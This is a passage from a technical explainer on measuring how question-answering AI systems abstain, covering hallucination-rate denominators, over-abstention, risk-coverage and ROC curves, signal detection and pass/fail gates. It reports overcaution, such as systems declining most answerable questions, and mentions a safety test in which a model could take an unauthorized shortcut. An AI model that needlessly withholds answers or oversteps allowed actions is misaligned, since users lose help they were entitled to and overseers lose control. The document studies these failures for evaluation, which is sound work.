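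The first four rows sort questions by whether the evidence is present, which only the tester knows. A user sees an answer or an abstention and wants to know whether to believe it. For an answer, the relevant denominator is all answers given, and System B's answers are more trustworthy than System A's. For an abstention, the relevant denominator is all abstentions, and System B looks worse because half of its abstentions are on questions the context could have answered. A lawyer who asks System B whether a contract limits liability and gets an abstention should still read the contract.

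These two user-facing figures change with the share of questions that lack evidence, even when the system's behavior stays the same. On a test where half the questions lack evidence, 80% of System B's abstentions would be justified. If only 5% lacked evidence, about 17% would be. This partly explains the Bangor system's poor NIL precision, since fewer than one question in ten had no answer. If half the questions had lacked an answer, the same behavior would have produced a NIL precision of about 76% instead of 24.7%.

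A tester can still report rates that don't depend on the mix. The five outcomes fall into two groups of known size, so the competence rate, the over-abstention rate and the honesty rate are enough to determine all five. With these rates and an estimate of their own mix, users can calculate every other row of the table.

"Abstention recall" has more than one definition. At TREC, it meant the share of evidence-absent questions on which a system abstained, which is 60% for System A. Wen and colleagues also include wrong answers to evidence-present questions in the denominator, which lowers System A's recall to 42.9%. On their view, a model should abstain whenever it is likely to be wrong, so a wrong answer is a missed abstention even if the evidence was there. Wilcox and colleagues use this version and point out that it differs from recall restricted to questions without a valid answer. A reader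 who assumed the narrower meaning would think System A had failed to abstain on more than half of the evidence-absent questions, when it failed on 40%.

### Why there are several "hallucination rates"

The term "hallucination" defines only the numerator of a hallucination rate, which counts answers that are unsupported or plainly wrong. Evaluators have chosen different denominators, so System A's hallucination rate could be any of the following.

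- 40%, if the denominator is the 200 evidence-absent questions. NoMIRACL uses this definition, and Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, calls a similar measure "hallucination-when-should-abstain".
- 20%, if the denominator is the 800 answers that it gave.
- 16%, if the denominator is all 1,000 questions, as in CRAG.
- 44.4%, if the denominator is the 360 responses that were not correct answers, as in AA-Omniscience.

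System B's figures in the same order are 10%, 9.4%, 6% and 14.3%. System B does better on all four, but a vendor could make the two systems look almost equal by quoting 16% for System A and 14.3% for System B.

The last denominator is the least intuitive. Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, and Jackson and colleagues want to know what a model does when it fails to give that answer. They therefore exclude correct responses and measure what share of the rest are wrong answers instead of admissions of ignorance. This is sensible to measure, but the rate can rise when a system improves. Suppose System A correctly answered the 80 evidence-present questions that it now declines. It would make no new mistakes, yet its rate would rise from 160/360 (44.4%) to 160/280 (57.1%) because the denominator would shrink. On a grounded test, the denominator also includes justified abstentions,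 so adding evidence-absent questions would change the rate too.

The false-answer rate, 40% for System A, has neither problem, but it does not count wrong answers to questions that have evidence. System A gave 80 of these, as many as it gave to evidence-absent questions. They affect only its competence rate, where they are part of the shortfall from 100%.

### How the better extractor can have the lower competence rate

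A system can fall short on competence by declining too often or by answering wrongly. To separate these, split the competence rate into the share of evidence-present questions that the system answered and the share of those answers that were correct:

correct ÷ evidence-present = (answered ÷ evidence-present) × (correct ÷ answered)

The first factor is one minus the over-abstention rate, and the second is extraction accuracy. So:

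**Competence rate = (1 − over-abstention rate) × extraction accuracy**

The competence rate is 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.80 for System A and 0.775 × 0.935 = 0.725 for System B. When System B answers, it is right more often than System A, but it answers so many fewer questions that its competence rate is 7.5 points lower. A developer who saw only the competence rates might try to improve System B's reading, even though most of its lost points come from abstaining.

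The same thing happened at TREC in 2004. The Bangor system answered 150 of the 208 questions that had an answer and got 86.0% of those 150 right. The Language Computer system answered 206 and got 80.1% of them right. Bangor had the higher extraction accuracy, but its competence rate was 62.0%, 17 points below Language Computer's 79.3%.

The identity also helps to interpret the effect of a prompt. Madhusudhan and colleagues wrote 900 multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo with and without a warning about the consequences of wrong answers. With the warning, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 48.0% to 42.6%, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Its overall abstention rate rose from 20.3% to 34.0%. Half of the questions were answerable, so its over-abstention rate must have risen from 7.8% to 17.2%. Of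 the answerable questions it attempted, it therefore got 52.1% right without the warning and 51.4% with it. The model was about as good at picking the right option as before, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy on answerable questions came from abstaining more.

Extraction accuracy shouldn't be used as a measure of competence, though, because its denominator includes only the questions the system chose to answer. A program that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 799 has an extraction accuracy of 100%. System B may look better than System A only because it declined the hardest 180 questions, and System A might have done just as well if it had answered only the other 620. To find out whether System B is better at reading, an evaluator would have to compare the two on questions that both answered, or make both answer every question.

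### Counting only the questions a model can answer

The over-abstention rate counts every needless abstention equally, but some do the user no harm. If System B declines a question it would have got wrong, the user avoids a wrong answer. A fairer measure of the harm caused by caution might count only the abstentions that replace correct answers.

Setiawan does this in a test of three small models with several prompts. For each model, he first finds the questions that it answers correctly when all the retrieved passages support the answer, using a prompt that tells it to abstain if the context is insufficient. These questions form the model's capability set. The measure, which he calls false abstention cost, is then:

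False abstention cost = abstentions on questions in the capability set ÷ all questions in the capability set

Suppose that System B, with no option to abstain, would answer 700 of the 800 evidence-present questions correctly. Those 700 are the 580 it already gets right and 120 of the 180 it now declines. With these 700 as the capability set, its false abstention cost is 120/700, or 17.1%, compared with an over-abstention rate of 22.5%. The false abstention cost excludes the other 60 abstentions because System B would have answered those questions wrongly.

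The weakness is in how the evaluator determines what a model can do. Setiawan's reference prompt encourages abstention, and any question the model declines under it is excluded from the capability set. With fully supportive passages, the reference prompt's measured loss of answers is therefore zero by construction, however many good answers it suppresses.

The prompt that mentioned abstaining lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, compared with a prompt that didn't, even though the passages supported an answer in every case. Of the 378 responses that changed from an answer to an abstention, 54.2% had been wrong, so abstaining was an improvement. The other 45.8%, about 173, had been correct. None of these lost correct answers counts against the prompt that mentioned abstaining, and the prompt that didn't mention it scores slightly worse, at 0.2%.

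An evaluator could avoid most of this by building the capability set with a prompt that requires an answer. The 173 lost answers would then count against the cautious prompt. A lucky guess would still put a question into the set, so it would be safer to ask each question several times and keep only those the model consistently gets right.

That would help compare prompts for one model, but comparing models is harder because each has its own denominator. A weak model that can answer 200 of the 800 questions and a strong one that can answer 700 might both falsely abstain on 10% of the questions they can answer. The weak model would withhold 20 correct answers and the strong one 70, but the strong one would still give the user 450 more correct answers.

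## A curve of answering thresholds instead of two single rates

A developer can often trade one rate for the other without improving the model. Hasanov and colleagues did this with some of their models, which score a list of options that includes abstaining and pick one. They added a fixed bonus to the score for abstaining, so a model abstained whenever its best answer outscored abstaining by less than the bonus. As they raised the bonus from 0.5 to 10, the models eventually abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions, but at high settings they got fewer of the answerable ones right. Bonuses of about 1 to 4 gave the best balance.

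One model can therefore produce many pairs of rates. System A's 80% and 60% come from one setting of its answering threshold, and System B might just be System A with a higher threshold. On this view, evaluators should compare systems across many threshold settings.

Pooled accuracy can barely change when the answering threshold changes. Gan and colleagues scored their models at three thresholds, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points because so few of their items lacked evidence. The models' answer rate on those items changed more.

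### Selective prediction

*Selective prediction* means letting a model withhold some of its predictions. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. The usual method, set out formally in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), gives each prediction a confidence score and releases only the predictions whose scores reach a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

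System A has 80% coverage and 20% risk, while System B has 64% coverage and 9.4% risk. System A might match System B's risk if it dropped its least confident answers.

A *risk-coverage curve* would settle that. You draw one by sorting a system's answers from most to least confident, then lowering the threshold past one answer at a time. Here is an invented example with five answers.

| Confidence of the next answer | Right or wrong | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
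|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Someone who can tolerate a risk of 5% would set the threshold at 0.90 and accept 40% coverage. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) summarizes risk across all the thresholds. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the average of the last column, which is about 0.20 here. Lower is better, but even a perfect ordering, with both wrong answers last, would score 0.13 because two of the five answers are wrong.

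*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that finds the threshold for a level of risk the user chooses. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, the method could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the classifier's five best guesses would omit the right label for at most 2% of the images it answered. The classifier still answered almost 60% of the images.

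The curve also lets whoever deploys the system decide later how to weigh wrong answers against abstentions. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener preferred to study risk against coverage because it is often hard to quantify how much harm declining to answer does. Kalai and colleagues had the same difficulty setting a penalty for wrong answers.

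For grounded question answering, though, risk-coverage curves are flawed because selective risk, like precision, depends on the mix of questions. A system that answers every question has a risk of at least 20% on the invented test, and at least 50% on a test where half the questions lack evidence.

### The ROC curve

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve avoids this by giving each kind of question its own axis. The horizontal axis shows the false-answer rate, and the vertical axis shows the share of evidence-present questions that the system answers, rightly or wrongly.

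When the threshold is high enough, the system answers nothing, which puts it in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each evidence-present question that the system begins to answer moves the point up, and each evidence-absent one moves it to the right, until the system answers everything and reaches the top right corner. If the system can't tell the two kinds of question apart, the curve follows the diagonal. A good system's curve rises steeply at first because the system starts with the questions that have evidence.

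The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence-present question ranks above a randomly chosen evidence-absent one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Many papers report the AUROC of a different curve, for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

System A is at 40% on the horizontal axis and 90% on the vertical axis, and System B is at 10% and 77.5%. Neither point is better on both axes. Comparing the curves would require results at other thresholds or an assumption about their shape.

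### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, supplies such an assumption. Applied here, it assumes that each question gives the system some amount of apparent support for an answer. Evidence-present questions give more support on average, but the two groups overlap because near-miss passages can look supportive and real evidence can be hard to spot. The system answers when the support exceeds its threshold.

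In the simplest version, support follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, and two numbers describe the system. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centers. The system leans toward answering when *c* is negative and toward abstaining when it is positive.

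Both come from the two answering rates. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. If *H* is the share of evidence-present questions answered and *F* is the false-answer rate:

- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51 |
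| System B | 77.5% | 10% | 0.76 + 1.28 = 2.04 | −½ × (0.76 − 1.28) = 0.26 |

On these assumptions, System B is more cautious than System A and also better at telling the two kinds of question apart. If System A raised its threshold until it answered only 10% of the evidence-absent questions, it would answer about 60% of the evidence-present ones, well short of System B's 77.5%. With this many questions, the gap of 0.5 in *d′* has a margin of error of about ±0.33.

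*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) uses a cruder measure that doesn't need bell curves. It subtracts the share of answerable questions that a model declines from the share of unanswerable questions that it declines. That gives 60 − 10 = 50 points for System A and 90 − 22.5 = 67.5 for System B, so System B discriminates better by this measure too. But the difference can change when the threshold moves, so the measure doesn't fully separate ability from caution.

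When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the theory to refusals of harmful requests, uses a standard correction that adds half a response to the count and one to the total. A system that answered none of 200 evidence-absent questions would then have a false-answer rate of 0.5/201, or 0.25%. With only 20 questions, the corrected rate would be 2.4% and *d′* would be about 0.8 lower for the same perfect record, so small tests can't measure very good systems.

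### What the theory shows about real models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether models know when to act, such as when to call a software tool. On one benchmark, two small models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to distinguish questions that needed the tool from those that didn't, was about equal, so the first model needed a lower threshold for calling the tool and the second a higher one.

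Larger models differ in the same way. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-style tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, made it wrong to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 held back on 79.0% of the flawed tasks and GPT-5.5 on 61.2%, but Opus 4.7 also passed fewer of the sound tasks, 76.1% against 87.3%. Their *d′* values, 1.73 and 1.78, were too close to separate, while their criteria were −0.01 and −0.47 (with the signs reversed to match those of Systems A and B), so the two models differed mostly in how ready they were to act.

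The same analysis can show what changed in a new release. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, *d′* rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, but the criterion shifted clearly toward acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, was better than Gemini 3 Flash at telling the tasks apart, with a *d′* of 2.06 compared with 1.49. Neither study tests grounded question answering, but the same problem arises in both, because the two rates can move together.

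Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria from different benchmarks. A criterion's zero point is the midpoint between a benchmark's two groups of questions, which need not match the midpoint of another benchmark. If an evaluator replaced irrelevant passages with near-miss ones, a system's criterion would change even if its threshold did not. Its *d′* would probably also fall.

### The equal-variance assumption

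The figures for Systems A and B assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. An evaluator can't check this with only one point per system, but with several points can plot *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*). The points fall on a straight line for bell curves of any width, and the line has a slope of 1 if the widths are equal.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) did this for three small models answering trivia questions from memory. The two groups were correct and incorrect answers, and the measure of support was the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, because support varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones.

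Slopes like that would greatly affect this comparison. The straight line through System A's point and System B's point has a slope of 0.51. If both systems had that slope, they would lie on one curve, and System B would be equivalent to System A with a higher threshold. At a slope of 0.52, System A with a 10% false-answer rate would answer about 77% of the evidence-present questions, almost the same as System B. At 0.84 it would answer about 66%. System B keeps its lead at any shared slope above 0.51, but the size of the lead depends on the slope, which can't be determined from the two pairs of rates. Cacioli's slopes come from a different task, so they don't establish the slope for these systems. Running each system at a second threshold would help much more.

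That requires a control that moves only the threshold. Temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't meet this requirement, because Cacioli found that raising it changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity. One model's AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Changing the temperature changes the answers as well as the confidence in them. Rewording the prompt also moves the threshold, but it may affect other things too.

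### A detector set very high

A system can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions well and still have a threshold that few people would accept. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected multiple-choice questions for two finance qualifications in *FinExam-10K*. Some had shared a table or case description and lost it when they became separate items, so the evidence needed to answer them was missing. Lin and colleagues used a detector to decide which of 1,199 questions the model should answer. About half of these questions were missing evidence.

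| | Detector let the model answer | Detector flagged as unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence present (600) | 280 | 320 |
| Evidence absent (599) | 4 | 595 |

Selective accuracy, the share of given answers that were correct, rose from 57.55% to 85.92%. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions left it at 57.56%, so the detector was clearly picking up something real. But the model now answered only 23.7% of the questions, because the detector had flagged 53.3% of the answerable ones. Wrong answers fell from 509 to 40, and correct answers fell from 690 to 244. (Some of the lost correct answers were to questions without evidence, which a model can get right on a multiple-choice exam by guessing or from memory.)

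By the formulas above, the detector has a *d′* of about 2.4 and a criterion of about 1.3. It separates the two kinds of question better than System B does, but its threshold is much stricter. If the equal-variance assumption holds, moving the threshold to the midpoint would let through about 88% of evidence-present questions and 12% of evidence-absent questions. This estimate rests on only four errors, but it suggests that the detector's problem is mostly where its threshold is set.

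The sample was also more balanced than the full benchmark, where about three-quarters of the questions have their evidence. With that mix, the same detector would let through roughly 35%. Lin and colleagues regard the detector as a risk signal, not a policy ready for deployment.

### How far a threshold can take a model

If a model's confidence ranks its answers poorly, any threshold that withholds most of its wrong answers will also withhold many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this is usually the case when models answer factual questions from memory. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless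 for deciding which answers to withhold.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would discard about 28% of its correct answers. That share drops below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. They conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly, and that most gains in factual accuracy have come from encoding more facts in models, not from improving their ability to detect gaps in what they encode.

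The studies date from 2024 and 2025, and some used models as old as GPT-4, so current models may well do better. Grounded question answering may also be easier in this respect, since the model has a passage to check. The equal-variance formula gives Systems A and B areas of 0.86 and 0.93. These aren't comparable with Yona and colleagues' figures, because they measure how well a system separates questions with evidence from questions without it, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

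### Systems with only a few thresholds

Drawing a curve requires a confidence score for each question, and many deployed models don't provide a usable one. The best candidates are the probabilities a model assigns to its words, but not every provider releases them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI and Claude among the services that don't. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), however, obtained them from OpenAI, and from Gemini through one of Google's two interfaces. Access therefore seems to vary with the model and the interface.

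An evaluator can always ask the model how confident it is, but the answers may allow only a few thresholds. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether film reviews were positive, it gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half the time it gave exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of its verdicts raised accuracy to 97.9%. The next available threshold raised accuracy above 98% but meant rejecting 39.7%.

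Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found the same across 25 combinations of model and test. The models' stated confidence ranked the answers surprisingly well but gave only 1 to 13 thresholds. Combining the answers to ten sub-questions gave up to 282 thresholds, but it took ten times as many calls and sometimes ranked the answers worse.

With so few real points, the score depends on how the evaluator joins them. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods by the area under a similar curve. One method, which asks the model several times and measures how often its answers agree, ranked first with straight lines between the points and last with steps. They recommend steps because a straight line passes through points that no threshold can produce.

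### Two reasons for low confidence

A model may be unsure because the passage lacks the answer or because the answer is hard to find. A curve built from answers ranked by how likely they are to be correct does not separate these two causes. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a passage saying that Normandy had long been exporting fighting horsemen. Asked for a major Norman export, the model variously answered armor, horses and knights. Its answers varied as they might if the passage lacked the answer, even though the passage stated it.

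In a test on medical cases, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence fell by about 5 points when information was missing, and that it also fell when the evidence was merely weaker. A confidence threshold would withhold answers in both cases. This may suit a user who only wants to avoid errors, but it doesn't measure whether the system detected that the evidence was absent. Wen and colleagues also caution that confidence is a poor indicator of whether a question can be answered at all.

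An ROC curve based on whether the evidence is present avoids this confusion, as does the *d′* calculated for Systems A and B. But the curve does not measure whether the answers are right, so it needs to be reported with extraction accuracy. It also depends on correct labels. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), one small model's AUROC for detecting insufficient context was close to chance under one set of labels and 0.72 under another, even though the retriever was the same.

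### Users get one setting

Someone who uses System B can't change its threshold, so a better curve doesn't give them the answers the system needlessly withholds. The area under a curve also averages in thresholds that nobody would choose, such as one at which the system answers 3% of questions. Because two curves can cross, the system with the better area can be worse at the one threshold available to users.

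Some evaluators therefore report particular points on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on scientific reasoning, gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area under the curve. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far the actual risk is from the target at the chosen threshold. If a threshold is meant to limit errors to 5% but the error rate on new questions is 8%, the gap is 3 percentage points.

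*UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can make the same number of errors at every level of coverage, and so have identical risk-coverage curves and the same AURC, even though one system's errors are worse for users.

The curve is most useful to people who can change the answering threshold. A developer who sees System B's *d′* and criterion could try lowering its threshold before paying for more training. If the equal-variance assumption held, System B could match System A's 40% false-answer rate while answering 96% of the evidence-present questions, compared with System A's 90%.

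## Treating each rate as a red line

If a hospital's assistant invents a drug dose that isn't in its guidelines, its correct answers to a hundred other questions don't help the patient who receives that dose. The same is true for a defendant whose lawyer relies on an invented precedent. A composite score lets enough correct answers make up for such an error, however heavy the penalty. Supporters of red lines want a limit on each rate so that one can't make up for the other.

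Weighing benefits against harms would also count the help patients got from the hundred correct answers. That seems right where errors do little harm or users can easily spot them, but less convincing where an error does severe, lasting harm to someone who never agreed to the trade-off. Competence needs a minimum too, because a doctor who gets only abstentions has to work without the guidelines, which can also hurt patients.

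### The two-limit rule

A system passes only if it meets both limits:

- Competence rate ≥ *c*
- False-answer rate ≤ *f*

A cap of 15% on false answers is the same as an honesty line of 85%. With *c* at 70% and *f* at 15%, System A fails because it answers 40% of the evidence-absent questions. System B passes, with 72.5% correct answers and 10% false answers. If the buyer raised *c* to 75%, neither system would pass, but a ranking by composite score would still put one of them first.

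A cap of 15% allows 30 fabrications in 200 questions, even though correct answers can't make up for a fabricated one. No finite test can show that a system meets a cap of zero, so a buyer has to pick some rate they can accept.

The two limits can also allow a system that gives many wrong answers when evidence is present. A system that answered 560 of the 800 evidence-present questions correctly and the other 240 wrongly would meet a competence limit of 70%, and those 240 answers could do as much harm as fabrications. A buyer who worries about this needs a third limit, on wrong answers to evidence-present questions. System A answers 10% of these questions wrongly, and System B 5%.

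### Maximizing competence under a cap

A developer who can move the answering threshold may prefer a variant of the rule that fixes the cap on false answers and then maximizes the competence rate under it. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a problem of the same form, finding the test that detects the most real effects for a fixed chance of a false alarm. Here, a false alarm is an answer to an evidence-absent question, and a detection is an answer to an evidence-present one. On an ROC curve, the solution is the highest point at or to the left of the cap. With a cap of 10%, System A could answer only about 60% of the evidence-present questions, if the equal-variance assumption holds. Some of those answers would be wrong, so its competence rate would be even lower, and the rule would favor System B, whose rate is 72.5%.

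Neyman and Pearson's method maximizes the number of questions answered, but a buyer wants correct answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) therefore maximizes the share of a model's correct answers that are kept, under two separate caps. The model may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most 50% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given to answerable ones. Wagner tested five small models on questions without passages. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a single threshold on the model's confidence met both caps but kept only 5 of 16 correct answers in the final test. Confidence barely distinguished wrong answers from unanswerable questions, so the threshold had to be very strict. Adding a second threshold, on a signal read from the model's internal state, kept 12 of the 16, a large difference on a small sample.

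The opposite problem is to fix the share of questions a system must answer and minimize its errors. This would suit a help desk with a quota. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the deep learning version of this problem to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019).

A threshold that keeps the error rate under the cap on one set of questions may not do so on another. Conformal risk control methods use labeled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new questions under the cap, provided the new questions resemble the examples. Some versions control the average error rate, and others control the chance of exceeding the cap. *SAFER* (2025) uses a related method to decide how many candidate answers to draw from a model, and abstains if no number up to its maximum meets the user's cap. The procedure in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models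 with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) likewise reports that a cap is unattainable if no threshold meets it.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a system may need to abstain a minimum amount to meet a cap on selective risk, even if it abstains only when it would otherwise be wrong. If a system that never abstained would be wrong on a share *μ* of questions, and the cap is *α*, it must abstain on at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of all questions. Suppose again that System B, with no option to abstain, would get 700 questions right and the other 300 wrong, including all 200 without evidence. To bring its selective risk down to 5%, it would have to abstain on at least 26.3% of questions. It now abstains on 36%, but its selective risk is still 9.4%.

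### LatWeave and the need for both limits

A cap on false answers is easy to meet when it is the only requirement. If System A withheld three-quarters of its answers at random, its false-answer rate would fall from 40% to about 10%, but its competence rate would also fall, from 80% to about 20%. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision.

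LatWeave, a real system presented in *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), has come close to this. It uses a language model to extract facts from documents into a structured store called a lattice, and to translate each question into conditions on those facts. Ordinary code then looks for entries that meet all the conditions, and abstains if there are none. One of its test sets was IIRC, whose question writers couldn't see the linked documents that might hold the answers, so some questions have no answer.

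| LatWeave on IIRC | Answerable (95) | Unanswerable (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 93 | 34 |

LatWeave's honesty rate is 97.1%, but its competence rate is 1.1%, which is below any reasonable minimum. It answered 2.1% of the answerable questions and 2.9% of the unanswerable ones, so these results give no evidence that it could tell them apart.

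Ren and colleagues report the low competence figure, but they summarize abstention with a "precision measure" of 0.9437, which hides the problem. It multiplies the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstained by one minus the share that it answered. Those are the same number, so the measure is just the honesty rate squared, and a program that never answered would score 1. They argue that abstaining is correct when the lattice doesn't contain the answer. However, for 50 of the 93 answerable questions that LatWeave declined, the lattice did contain it. (The system does much better elsewhere. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a test with templated questions, it got 86.5% exactly right.)

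Other systems fail in the opposite direction, answering when they should abstain. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a research paper and a type of weakness, such as a missing cost analysis, and asked them to describe the weakness or reply "None" if the paper didn't have it. GPT-5.1 produced a criticism in 98.1% of the cases where reviewers had raised one, but also in 68.6% of the 360 cases where the paper didn't have the weakness. It would have passed a gate based only on how often a model answers supported requests.

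Changes to a working system can also improve one rate while making the other much worse. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tried to speed up a RAG system by keeping only the three best sentences of the retrieved text. The system ran 2.9 times faster, and abstention on unanswerable questions about the collection's topics rose from 66% to 80%, enough to move it from failing to passing a red line of 75%. But correct answers fell from 75% to 44%, even though the shortened text still contained the answer in 96% of cases. The faster version failed the experiment's test, which was set in advance and allowed it to be at most 5 percentage points worse.

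### Passing on the bound instead of the observed rate

A test samples only some of the questions a system will face, so a system can meet a limit by luck. A stricter rule compares the limit with a confidence bound instead of the measured rate. The 95% upper bound on the false-answer rate is the highest true rate that would still produce as few false answers as the test found, or fewer, 5% of the time.

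The arithmetic is simplest when a system gives no false answers. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of no false answers in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. A system that gives no false answers in 154 questions could still have a true rate of about 1.9%. Solving the bound for *n* gives the number of questions an evaluator needs to test a given limit.

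| To show a false-answer rate below | Questions needed with no false answers | Questions needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For records with errors, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound from the binomial distribution. Wagner used it to certify his models. Qwen2.5-3B answered only one of 28 unanswerable questions (3.6%), but it failed because the upper bound was 16%, above the 15% cap. It would have passed with one false answer in 30 questions.

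System B's 20 false answers in 200 give an upper bound of 14.2%, which meets the 15% cap. Requiring the upper bound to meet the cap, rather than the observed rate, allows 21 false answers in 200 instead of 30. The competence limit is a minimum, so the lower bound must meet it. System B's lower bound is 69.8%, so it fails the 70% limit, although its observed rate met it. It would have passed with the same competence rate on 1,000 evidence-present questions.

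A system that breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that part of the test, whatever its result on the other, so requiring both bounds doesn't make it easier for a bad system to pass. A good system is more likely to fail, though, because it has to meet both.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated how often a gate promotes a worse version. The new version's true pass rate was 5 points below the old one's, and the tests had 20 to 200 cases. A gate that allowed a 3-point drop in the observed rate promoted 29% to 42% of these worse versions, while a gate that estimated the probability of a real drop promoted 22% to 35%. The improvement depended on sending versions to human review even when that probability was fairly low. With a higher cut-off, the probabilistic gate sometimes promoted more bad versions than the simple one. With 200 cases, the stricter gate also promoted fewer of the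 versions that were no worse than the old one, 76% compared with 82%.

A confidence bound accounts for luck in drawing the questions, but not for a change in the kind of question. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a security test in which the model could take an unauthorized shortcut. The model never tried to take it, but OpenAI warns that a zero rate on this test doesn't show that the model would stay within every boundary in real use.

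### Related questions and repeated attempts

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but many tests, including SQuAD 2.0, draw several questions from one passage. A system that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five about separate passages.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per passage and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. For example, 300 evidence-absent questions, five from each of 60 passages, with a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 3, so they count as about 100 independent questions. A perfect record then gives an upper bound of 3.0% instead of 1.0%. But a perfect record gives no way to estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count passages, which gives a bound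 of 4.9%. Wagner similarly counts groups of related questions in a further experiment. One of the 51 groups contained an error, which gives an upper bound of 9.0%.

Repeated attempts also weaken a gate. Suppose a developer submits ten versions, each with a true false-answer rate just above the limit, and tests each on a fresh sample. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the developer reuses the same questions instead, they can fix the specific failures from the last attempt without improving the system in general.

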